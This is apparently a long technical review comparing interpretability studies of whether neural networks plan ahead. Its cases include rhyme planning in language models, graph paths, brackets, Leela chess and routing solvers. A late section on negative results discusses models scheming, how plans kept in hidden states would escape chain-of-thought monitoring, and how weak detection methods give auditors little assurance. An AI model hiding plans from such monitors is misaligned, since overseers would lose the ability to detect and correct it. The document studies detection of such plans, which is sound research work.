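A spike at the final token is weak evidence about where a model chooses its word. When Jacopin injected random features instead of rhyme features, each usually had its strongest effect there too, measured on the word it promoted most. An edit at the final token can directly affect the next word, whether or not the model has planned ahead. The rhyme features did have a much larger effect. In Gemma, the rhyme feature gave its word a probability of 48%, whereas no random feature raised its top word above about 4 in a million.

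These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had no line left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut other prompts at the newline, steered the models at that point and let them write the whole last line. This experiment covered four combinations of model and transcoder and produced 8,640 lines, including unsteered ones for comparison.

The edit strongly affected the first word of the line rather than the rhyme word. In Gemma 2 2B with one transcoder, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the town, she went about." The newline was now the final token of the prompt, so the edit again determined the next word. The poem's original rhyme became only slightly less common, appearing in 188 of the 720 lines compared with 220 without steering.

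By the measure Jacopin chose in advance, 38 of the steered lines ended in the new rhyme, compared with 21 of the unsteered ones. But some of the 38 ended in "around", the word the edit was forcing into the line. Without the lines ending in "around", the counts were 23 and 17, which is not a clear difference.

Jacopin goes further and argues that steering removed rhymes that would have occurred naturally, because the number of lines with the new rhyme but without "around" anywhere fell from 17 to zero. This comparison is misleading, because steering left only 17 lines without "around", and at the unsteered rate fewer than one of those would have had the new rhyme. The data support only the conclusion that steering at the newline didn't noticeably change the rhyme.

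### A size threshold, or a plan the features miss?

Jacopin considers two explanations for why the newline seems inert. Planning at the newline may appear only above a certain model size, somewhere between 2.6B parameters and the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. Or the small models may have a plan, but in a form that the transcoder features miss.

The second is a serious possibility because of how Jacopin looked for features. Lindsey and colleagues had traced a finished line back to its features, but Jacopin could not do this and instead searched the transcoders for features whose output directions promote rhyme words. That method favours features that make a model output a word immediately, and a plan for the end of the line might use different ones. Jacopin then checked every feature active at the newline and found that those promoting the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the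 middle of a line, but again identified features only by the words they promote.

Patching avoids the problem because it copies everything in the hidden state, interpretable or not. Jacopin prepared poems identical up to the last word of the third line, where the rhyme differed, and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth. Replacing the newline's state at every layer with the state from a poem with the other rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

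The two newline states differed, so the newline contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme. Gemma 2 2B kept to the original rhyme in about 30% of lines with the patch and 28% without it. Because the model rhymed so seldom, even a perfect patch would probably have produced the new rhyme in only about 30% of lines, which is still far more than the observed 11 in 1,260.

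This makes a hidden plan at the newline unlikely in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin could not run the same test on Llama 3.2 1B, which rhymed in at most 8% of such poems. The patch also left the last word of the third line unchanged, so the model could still have retrieved the rhyme from it. Another possible explanation is that these models improvise. Jacopin considers this the simplest explanation, but one inferred from a lack of evidence for planning.

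### Differences of model and position

No two of these studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the newline controls the rhyme in the same model. Both groups that tested Gemma 3 27B found that it does. Maar and colleagues found little or no effect in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, as did Ma and Rui, and Jacopin's results for small models agree. The newline also controls the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B, according to one study of each.

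Size alone doesn't explain this pattern. Gemma 2 9B responds to edits at the newline, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B don't. Gemma 3 shows the effect at 27B but not at 12B, so a size threshold might exist within a family, but no single threshold can apply to all models.

Tokenization does not fully explain the difference either. Gemma 3 treats a comma and the following newline as two tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. This might lead Gemma to use the newline separately, but the smaller Gemma 3 models tokenize text the same way and show no effect. Ma and Rui do not identify what in the architecture or training makes Gemma 3 27B different.

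The remaining contrast between "all models plan" and "only one does" comes mostly from where the edit is made. In most models, an edit changes the rhyme when it is made at the last word of the first line but not when it is made at the newline. Maar and colleagues count success at either position as evidence of planning. Readers who think an edit at the last word is much the same as changing the prompt will count only success at the newline, and so will find evidence of planning in far fewer models.

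### Differences of tool

Ma and Rui found little difference between patching and steering vectors, but the choice of transcoder greatly affected Jacopin's results. With the same procedure, the largest increase in the injected word's probability ranged from less than fourfold to about ten-millionfold, depending more on the transcoder than on the model. In Qwen3 0.6B, replacing one injected feature with another changed the increase from 3.5-fold to more than 33,000-fold, though the larger increase still brought the word's probability to only 0.9%.

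A failure with one set of features is weak evidence about a model. The evidence is much stronger when a method that doesn't depend on features gives the same result, as patching did in Gemma 2 2B. A large relative increase in a word's probability is also poor evidence of control over the text, because a word that becomes thousands of times more likely may still be very unlikely.

### Differences of definition

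If lookahead alone counts as planning, there is little to dispute. In the largest model from each of the three families that Ma and Rui tested, probes can decode the upcoming rhyme at the end of the first line, whether or not later positions use that information.

Forward planning also has broad support if representing the rhyme's sound counts as planning, but much less if the model must already have chosen a word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude, but edits to open models have mostly changed the sound the line ends with. Maar and colleagues had limited success steering Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B between individual words, and they suspect that only larger models plan for specific words.

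Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model was improvising, but their criteria for planning differ from those of Maar and colleagues. A model that carried forward only a rhyme sound would fail the criteria of Nainani and colleagues, although Maar and colleagues would count it as planning. Nainani and colleagues also studied one couplet in detail, while Maar and colleagues averaged over a thousand couplets per rhyme family, so the result for that one couplet could be typical or exceptional without contradicting the average.

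### What remains in dispute

These distinctions leave one conflict unresolved. Maar and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 models plan backward successfully, while Hanna and Ameisen find little backward planning in the same family. Both use the term in roughly the same way, to mean that an early representation of the rhyme shapes the words leading up to it.

Both sets of measurements could still be correct. Suppose that one line in five ends with a prepared phrase such as "in the night", and that the other four contain no preparation. After a prepared phrase, regeneration gives the right rhyme 40% of the time, and after the others it does so 4% of the time, which is the chance level. The average is

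0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%

This is nearly three times chance, so the model passes the regeneration test. Now suppose that steering gives the new rhyme 40% of the time after an unprepared middle and 90% of the time after a prepared one. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the average would rise from 40% to

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

They seem to have tested at most 100 couplets per model, and a ten-point difference is easy to miss in a sample of that size. These numbers are invented, but they fit what Hanna and Ameisen saw in the larger models, where a few lines showed local planning and the overall result leaned slightly towards preparation. A bias in the regeneration test, such as a shared topic or a model that stops wherever a rhyme happens to fit, could also explain part of the gap.

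Applying Hanna and Ameisen's comparison to the lines that Maar and colleagues steered could settle part of the disagreement, because it would show whether the choice of edit led to the opposite conclusions.

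## How do the methods fare where the right answer is known?

The dispute over Qwen3 is hard to settle partly because nobody knows in advance whether a model planned a given line of verse. Artificial tasks and games remove some of this uncertainty. Whoever writes the rules knows which later steps a correct first step depends on, just as Wu and colleagues knew which sines their models would need. The rules eliminate enough explanations to expose some of the methods' mistakes, though they don't determine how a network reaches its answer.

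### Finding a path before taking the first step

*Internal Planning in Language Models* compares two tasks for small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small. In one, the model continues sentences of 16 to 67 symbols from an invented grammar, where nearby symbols constrain each other most. In the other, it reads the connections of a random graph in shuffled order and has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Suppose the connections are

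8–2, 1–5, 6–4, 9–7, 1–3, 4–2, 5–9, 1–6, 3–8

The paths 1-6-4-2 and 1-3-8-2 are both correct, while 1-5-9-7 is a decoy that never reaches node 2. The steps from node 1 to nodes 5 and 6 differ only in where they eventually lead.

The graphs for short paths have two correct routes, two decoys and some side branches. Picking one of the four routes at random would succeed at most half the time, but the trained models found a correct path in about 90% of cases. The output alone therefore shows that their first step takes later ones into account, which it could not show for couplets. In the long version, two of the three routes are correct, so random guessing could succeed up to two thirds of the time. One of the models succeeded only 60% of the time, which is no evidence that it compared the routes before taking its first step.

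To measure how far ahead the hidden states reach, the researchers compressed them into codes. One auxiliary network assigned the states from the whole prompt (almost 600,000 numbers for a typical short-path problem) to one of 256 codes. Another assigned the final-layer state at each later token to one of 64 codes. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

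I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose there were only two prompt codes and two later codes, all equally common. If the prompt code always determined the later code, the mutual information would be 1 bit. If it predicted the later code correctly 80% of the time, the mutual information would be 0.28 bits, and if the two were unrelated, it would be 0. The auxiliary networks learn only to reconstruct the states they compress, so they can't learn to work out the later token themselves, as a probe can.

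On the grammar, the prompt's code carried about a fifth as much information about the model's state ten tokens later as about its state for the next token. On short paths, it carried more information about the second node after the start than about the first, and on long paths the information stayed fairly high throughout. The researchers conclude the planning horizon depends on the task and suggest the models may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

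Part of this has a simpler explanation. Node 2 has exactly two neighbours in every graph, and both lie on correct paths, while node 1 also connects to the decoys. A model can therefore narrow the last step before the goal to two candidates just by detecting which nodes appear next to 2. The tasks also contrast partly because they differ in how many continuations they allow. A grammar allows many, so a steep decline there doesn't show that the model lacks lookahead.

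### Training on several tokens, and paths not taken

The researchers also trained versions of the models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, using extra output layers that they ignored when the models generated text. They found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training, although multi-token training might be expected to lengthen the horizon. With multi-token training, the information declined only slightly more slowly on the grammar and was a little more even on long paths.

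They then checked whether a model's states on problems it had solved also contained information about the correct path it didn't take. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the information about that path to the information about a decoy.

| Paths | Training | Accuracy | Unused correct path relative to decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Short | Several tokens | 88% | 6.29 |
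| Long | Next token | 60% | 1.45 |
| Long | Several tokens | 85% | 1.82 |

All four ratios are above 1, which the researchers interpret as awareness of alternatives. The ratios for short and long paths can't be compared, though, because the researchers gave each short path a single code but averaged over the separate nodes of each long path. A record of node 2's neighbours would also favour the unused correct path over the decoy, even if the model never traced that path back to the start.

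Mutual information alone would be misleading here, because it cannot distinguish a plan from a partial record of the prompt. The model's high accuracy on short paths provides the evidence that it used the connections to choose its first step. On the grammar, probes would have understated lookahead. In a larger model with more than 300 million parameters, they predicted the next token but were not clearly better than chance at any later one. Mutual information also fell steeply with distance, but in the smaller models about a fifth of it remained ten tokens ahead.

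### Matching brackets

Unlike the path-finding study, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) intervened on the hidden states, in a task where every relevant variable could be computed. The models learned sequences of nested brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ), with at least 20 kinds of bracket. An opening bracket guarantees that its partner will appear later, much as the first line of a couplet calls for a rhyme.

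Three variables describe the state of such a sequence. *Depth* is the number of brackets still open. *Distance* is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The *top of the stack* is the most recent bracket still open, and it alone determines which closing bracket is allowed next.

The models had two layers with one attention head each. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back. Probes partly recovered depth (a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values) and distance (0.35). A probe for the top of the stack was always right.

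Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the probes had found. Removing the depth directions did not change accuracy in the harder versions of the task. For distance, they removed between 2 and 64 of the hidden state's 64 dimensions and, as a comparison, removed the same number of random dimensions. The table shows the accuracy lost on widely separated pairs, in percentage points.

| Dimensions removed | Distance directions | Random directions |
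|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing a few distance directions did almost no harm, although removing random ones did a lot. By contrast, preventing the closing position from attending to the correct opening bracket in the second layer lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

Activation patching pointed to the same step. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, which made the model close it wrongly, and then restored the original hidden state at the closing position. Restoring it before the second layer's attention had no effect, while restoring it afterwards fully repaired the answer. The failure of the earlier patches is the informative result. The full repair is guaranteed, as they acknowledge, because the rest of the computation at that position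 then has the same input as in the original run.

The probes and the ablations would each be misleading on their own. The probes might suggest that the models count depth or measure distance to choose a bracket, while the ablations suggest that they do neither. The model does seem to use some information about depth and distance to find the right bracket. Attention compares a *query* vector from the reading position with a *key* vector from each position it could read. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from these vectors, the share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32.

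The timing of the edit may explain the conflict. The probes read the output of the last layer, and removing a direction there can't change the attention to the bracket, which the model has already computed. Because removing random directions was so damaging elsewhere, removing them from the queries and keys would show how specific the later result is.

The bracket models resemble the Qwen-3 models that look back for a rhyme near the end of a line. The type of the closing bracket can be read long before the bracket is due, which is lookahead in the weakest sense, but the model retrieves the type from the opening bracket when the closing bracket is due.

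### A chess network that looks ahead

In an earlier test, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. The network is not a language model. It takes in a whole board, keeps a hidden state for each of the 64 squares and outputs probabilities for the next move only. Every square can attend to every other. The researchers ran the network without its usual search program, so any lookahead had to happen inside the network.

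The Leela study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker version could not, each with a single winning move. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player's next move wins. That last move is called the third because the opponent's reply counts as the second.

In the patching experiment, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied one square's hidden state from the run on the altered board into the run on the original board. Copying the state of the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by an average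 of only 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

Probing and patching gave different results for the opponent's moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and found that probes could also read the opponent's replies, but that patching the squares of those replies had no notable direct effect. Probing alone would not have distinguished the replies from the player's own moves, and patching alone might have suggested that the network doesn't represent the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest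 that this may be because the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not see what happens when lookahead works and the answer is still wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the hidden states after each layer into move probabilities. They collected 8,648 of what they call forgotten puzzles, in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not.

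The evidence for lookahead was much the same as in solved puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching its destination still lowered the probability of the correct first move. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward block.

Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, using a direction computed from ordinary games, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the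 edit did not simply make it better at chess.

Leela's representation of the winning line affected its move probabilities, but another influence was stronger, and it played a different move. An observer who saw only the move would have concluded that Leela had not found the winning line, and one who studied only the lookahead mechanism would have wrongly expected it to play the right move. A language model could likewise represent one rhyme in advance and write another, and the finished line would not show the first.

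### Planning a route one stop at a time

Leela makes a single choice per run. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that build a whole sequence, which is closer to how a language model writes. The main task is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map once and returns to the start. At each step, the network chooses the next point from those it has not yet visited.

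The study compares three networks, AM, POMO and LEHD. AM and POMO process the map once in many layers and then choose each stop with a small final stage. LEHD processes the map in few layers at first and then uses six layers for every choice. On maps of 100 evenly scattered points, the size used in training, LEHD's routes were 0.57% longer than the best possible and POMO's were 0.85% longer. On maps of 500 points, LEHD's were 1.62% longer and POMO's were 34.01% longer. Judged only by their routes on the 100-point maps, the two networks would have seemed about equally good at planning.

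Askari and colleagues trained probes to identify the point a network would visit several steps later. The table gives their accuracy for LEHD's fifth decision layer on maps of 100 points. The last column covers only decisions where LEHD didn't go to the nearest unvisited point, since a probe might otherwise succeed by following a chain of near neighbours.

| Steps ahead | All decisions | Next stop not the nearest |
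|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 19.7% |

Accuracy for AM and POMO dropped sharply after the first step. The nearest-point control removes the simplest shortcut, but a probe could still predict much of a sensible route from the layout of the points. A probe given only the coordinates would show how much of LEHD's advantage comes from its own computation.

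Askari and colleagues intervened on LEHD to test whether it uses this information. They took the network's second choice for the next stop and worked out the route it would follow from there. They then used the directions found by the probes to strengthen the future-stop signal for the points two to five steps along that route. LEHD's preference shifted towards its second choice, even though they had not altered either candidate for the next stop. Shifting the same points' representations in random directions, or strengthening the signal for points much further along the route, had little effect.

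In a second experiment, the researchers changed the map instead of the hidden states. They moved the later points so that the alternative route became shorter, but kept both candidates for the next stop in place. LEHD again shifted towards that route, while POMO responded much less. This is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe having found the right direction or on the network handling an unnatural state.

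The result of patching the starting point is harder to interpret. Partway through a route, the researchers replaced the starting point's representation with that of a visited point in a very different direction. When the two directions were nearly opposite, LEHD's order for the remaining stops was closer to the reverse of its original order (a score of 0.54) than to the original (0.39). POMO's order barely changed, scoring 0.96 against the original.

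The route has to end where it began, so this edit in effect gives LEHD a new destination. The destination was part of the input, so the edit resembles changing the last word of a couplet's first line. Patching alone would have shown only that LEHD uses its destination. The evidence that it had already computed stops along the way comes from the probes and the moved points.

### What does not carry over to ordinary text

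The methods' failures probably carry over to larger models better than their successes do. If a probe can read a variable that a two-layer network barely uses, the same can happen in a larger network. The successes depended on several conditions that have no counterpart when a language model writes a couplet.

In chess and routing, the future choices are already part of the input. The third move has a destination square with its own hidden state, and a later stop has coordinates that an experimenter can change. In a couplet, the word "school" has no position until the model writes it, so a researcher has to guess where the model might store it beforehand and in what form. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence that the model has no plan. Attention in Leela also runs in both directions, so information about a later move can flow directly to the square of an earlier one, while a language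 model has to store a plan at a position it has already processed.

The tasks also have few right answers. A path either reaches node 2 or doesn't, and each chess puzzle has one winning line, so researchers know what a probe should find and when the model is wrong. A couplet can end acceptably in dozens of ways, so a probe trained to find "school" may fail because the model was preparing for "pool".

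The researchers chose these problems because they require foresight, and in most of the chess experiments they kept only those that the network solved. The results show that networks can learn to look ahead, but not how often a model does so when it writes an email, where a locally sensible next word is usually good enough. Jenner and colleagues say that they can't draw immediate conclusions about large language models from their findings, and that chess may favour lookahead unusually strongly.

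Results from small networks may also make mechanisms seem simpler than they are in large ones. Blocking one connection almost destroyed the bracket models' accuracy, but those models had only two attention heads. When Sharma and colleagues trained four similar models to make verbs agree with their subjects in simple template sentences, blocking one connection reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth also carried the information through its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both routes. A model with thousands of heads has many more ways to carry the same information.

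## What standard of proof should a claim of lookahead meet?

Researchers cannot check whether a model planned a couplet the way they can check the winning line of a chess puzzle. They have to decide how much evidence is enough, and they have set different standards.

### Where researchers draw the line

Dong and colleagues propose the weakest standard. They conclude that a model plans its response if a probe can predict some property of that response from the end of the prompt with more than trivial accuracy. Their best argument is that the probes had little capacity to compute the property themselves. Accuracy stopped improving before the probes reached 128 hidden units, and about eight were enough to predict whether an answer would be correct. Accuracy also varied by layer, peaking in the middle layers for response length and in later ones for the choice of animal, which suggests that the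 model had computed something beyond the wording of the prompt. But it could have computed the difficulty of the question rather than a plan for the answer.

In models such as Qwen3 32B, probes could read the rhyme at the newline, but it had almost no effect on the output, so Ma and Rui ask for more evidence than a readable rhyme. Even a successful swap of hidden states leaves some doubt. Ma and Rui say of their own result for Gemma 3 27B that the newline's state might matter only when an experimenter inserts a different one. They suggest causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace the activations that should be irrelevant if their explanation is correct and check whether the model still behaves normally.

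Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, also require that the later word affect the words before it. Planning ordinarily means working out which steps lead to a goal, and Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier studies looked only for the goal. A model that represents the sound "-ight" but doesn't use it until the line is nearly over has a goal of sorts, but it hasn't worked out any steps. One drawback of this standard is that it excludes a model that commits early to an ending that would fit almost any wording, such as "Austin" after "The capital of Texas is".

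Nainani and colleagues add that the early representation must encode the specific later word. They also have a good reason for this requirement. Almost any strong edit to an early state will change the text that follows, so the change alone reveals little about what the state contained. If a feature promotes the token "1", experimenters can test the specific prediction that "1" will disappear when they suppress the feature.

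A name can be a coincidence, though. The search checks the ten or so tokens that each feature promotes most, for 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If the lists were spread evenly over the vocabulary, any given token would turn up in about one of them by chance:

25,000 × 10 / 256,000 ≈ 1

Nainani and colleagues did find features that met all their criteria although the other tokens on the list seemed unrelated to the task.

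### Content, processing and guidance

In *Before the Choice*, Sion separates three claims that a researcher might make about a model, each of which needs its own evidence. *Content* is information about a possible later state. *Processing* is constructing, updating or organising that information. *Guidance* is the information's causal contribution to what the model finally does.

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded brain activity as rats approached a difficult junction in a maze. The locations they decoded from this activity moved ahead of the rat, sometimes along one path and then along another. That is evidence of a process that takes place over time, whereas a probe that reads a single hidden state can at most show what information the state contains. Neither would show that the information affected the rat's choice of path or the model's output.

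Sion lists five requirements for a claim about content:

- The researcher defines the future information to look for.
- The measurement comes before the output, at a stated position.
- The signal changes when the researcher changes that future.
- Controls rule out reconstruction from the prompt, from the model's choice and from the candidate answers.
- The instrument works on known cases, generalises to new ones and has enough data behind it to detect an effect.

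Sion's own experiments show how easily a study can fail the fourth requirement. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, chose between two first moves, A and B, in a small network of paths described in its prompt. A probe was then used to try to identify a state on the path that the model had rejected. In the original design this was the last state on that path, but in all 300 trial problems it was also the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have found it without following any path.

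Sion changed the probe's target to the second state on the rejected path and tested the probe on pairs of related problems. The probe got both problems right in only 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice. This failure is weak evidence about the model, because the probe also could not recover labels printed in the prompt.

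An improved probe, which represented each candidate by the model's hidden state at that candidate's label, got 69% of pairs right on development data. But there were only two states at that depth, one on each path, so the probe could have succeeded by elimination, without any information specific to the rejected path. A control that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other got 82%.

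Sion therefore gave the rejected path two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and swapped them between paired problems. The model's choice and the hidden states for the two candidates stayed the same. A predictor that uses only this information must give the same answer to both problems, so it is right about at most one of them and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The probe scored 52.1%, which is not clearly better than 50%.

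Before collecting the data, Sion switched from scoring pairs of problems to measuring accuracy on single problems. Sion had planned to count a pair as a success only if both answers were right, with chance at 25%. But a probe with no information that always gives opposite answers to the two problems gets both right half the time.

Sion organises the evidence into four contrasts. The third column of the table translates each one to a couplet.

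| Contrast | What the researcher does | Couplet version | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Swaps one possible future and keeps the rest as fixed as possible | Changes "fright" to "fear" | The signal tracks that future |
| Reconstruction resistance | Compares the probe with simpler predictors | Trains a predictor on the words of the first line | Those predictors don't explain the signal |
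| Prospective computation | Varies how much search the task needs and measures internal changes | Asks for a rarer rhyme | The data fit a particular kind of processing |
| Causal intervention | Alters the representation of a future | Replaces the newline's state | The representation contributes to the output, if the edit was selective |

Sion tested only the first two contrasts and presents the framework as a way to organise evidence, not as a validated test. The second contrast can only show that particular simple predictors fail, since a predictor as capable as the model could repeat the model's whole computation from the prompt. When the output is a text instead of a single choice, researchers also have to divide guidance into forward and backward planning.

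### One invented model, six verdicts

Suppose that researchers study a model's couplets, including one that rhymes "cool" with "school", and get these made-up results:

- **Text:** With the first line hidden and the last word removed, the model regenerates the right rhyme 12% of the time, against a chance level of 4%. After steering, it regenerates the new rhyme 11% of the time.
- **Probe:** A probe at the newline names the coming rhyme word in 45% of couplets. A predictor that sees only the words of the first line manages 30%.
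- **Intervention:** Replacing or steering the newline's state produces the new rhyme in half of the lines. But when the steered model completes both the old and the new wording, it reaches the new rhyme equally often.
- **Attribution graph:** Features for the sound "-ool" at the newline feed the last word. None of them has "school" among the tokens it promotes most.

| Standard | Verdict | Deciding result |
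|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The model plans | The probe beats chance |
| Ma and Rui | The newline is a causally active planning site | Replacing its state changes the rhyme |
| Maar and colleagues | The model plans successfully | Steering works, and regeneration beats chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Forward planning only | The new wording doesn't favour the new rhyme |
| Nainani and colleagues | No planning feature | No feature names "school" |
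| Sion | Content and guidance of the last word have support; processing is untested | The probe beats the simpler predictor, and the intervention works |

All six verdicts are compatible with a model that carries the sound of the rhyme to the newline and uses it to end the line, but seldom adjusts the middle of the line to fit it. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen reach different verdicts because they test the intervening words differently. If the new wording had raised the rate of the new rhyme from 40% to 65%, only Hanna and Ameisen's verdict would change.

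### Forecasting and explaining

The standard of proof should depend on how the claim will be used. Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to allocate computing resources based on expected response length, intervene when an answer is likely to be wrong, and show users a task's progress. These uses require only that the probe's predictions be reliable. A probe that predicts errors by detecting hard questions is still useful, whether or not the model planned anything.

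The forecast has to stay accurate on the prompts people actually send. Dong and colleagues' predictions of length and number of steps became less accurate on prompts from a different collection, though they still correlated with the true values. The probes also learned to predict the response the model gives under greedy decoding. Under sampling, one prompt can lead to many responses, so Dong and colleagues propose predicting an average or a whole distribution instead.

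Explaining how a model produces its text requires interventions, because a prediction can succeed without identifying a cause. Published claims often blur this difference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what their methods could establish, and finds that roughly half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The paper attributes this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. For example, "encodes a plan" could mean that a probe can decode the plan or that the model uses it.

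Research on whether models can explain their own answers has the same problem. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines the claim that a cue in the prompt influences the model's explanation, and not just its answer. The cue may be readable inside the network simply because its words are in the context, as the sound of "fright" is readable at the end of a first line. In these experiments, favourable statistics were never enough to show influence without controls for specificity.

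### When researchers find nothing

The claim that a model has no hidden plan needs the strongest proof. Hanna and Ameisen's concern about scheming shows why. Researchers have caught models scheming in experiments by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer, but a plan that stays in the hidden states would not appear there. Evidence against such a plan has to come from inside the model, and its strength depends on how reliably the method detects plans that exist.

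Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden plan. A method that detects such plans 40% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The probability of a plan is now

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) = 6.25%

The auditor has learned little. If the method detected 95% of plans, the same negative result would reduce the probability to about 0.6%. Without a detection rate, nobody can tell which situation applies.

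Sion's last experiment shows how to approach this. Before interpreting a failure to read the rejected path, Sion checked whether the probe could identify a state on the chosen path from among twelve candidates. It did so only 39.9% of the time, below the 80% Sion had required in advance, so Sion classified the first negative result as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, the probe reached 88.6%, and it identified the continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time. Sion treated the 52.1% on the rejected path as informative only after these checks, and only about this kind of probe. Sion did not run a confirmatory test because even with 600 new families of problems, it would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

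By this standard, Ma and Rui's negative results at the newline are fairly strong, because the same method worked at the last word in nearly all the same models and at the newline in Gemma 3 27B. Nainani and colleagues found no plan in Gemma 2 2B's couplet, but this result is harder to assess because they never ran their search on a model in which others had already shown that a rhyme was planned. It is unclear whether the search would have found "rabbit" in Claude.

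None of these controls measures how well a method would detect scheming. Researchers could train models to work towards a secret word or goal and measure how often a method finds it, but a plan that arises in ordinary training might take a different form. Hanna and Ameisen also note that a hidden goal may never produce a single revealing token to trace back from. They propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, which requires finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it. Their finding of little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters offers limited reassurance about larger models, particularly since planning increased with size.

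### Could one test settle it?

A claim of lookahead should probably not rest on a single test, because each test depends on assumptions that it cannot check. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. As they put it, "Validation is not identification." A result can match a prediction and still have another explanation. For instance, when researchers swap the model's internal state at the newline and the rhyme changes, they usually assume that the paired prompts differ only in rhyme and that the model handles the inserted state as it would a natural one. Lin and Liu want researchers to list such assumptions, stress-test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

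A causal test of the intervening words comes closest to settling a claim of planning, because one positive result can rule out several rival explanations. Experimenters could repeat Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of the old and new wording, but edit only the newline's state. They would then remove the edit and the last few words of each line, and let the model complete it. If the new wording leads to the new ending more often than the old wording does, the result cannot be due to a probe's own computation or to a model that leaves the rhyme until the last word. An unrelated edit of equal strength would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

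Such a result would not show how often the model plans on its own. To learn that, researchers would have to suppress a representation that was already active and check whether the wording stopped leading to the original ending, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit". A negative result would be less conclusive, because the edit may have missed part of the plan or the model may have chosen an ending that needed no preparation.
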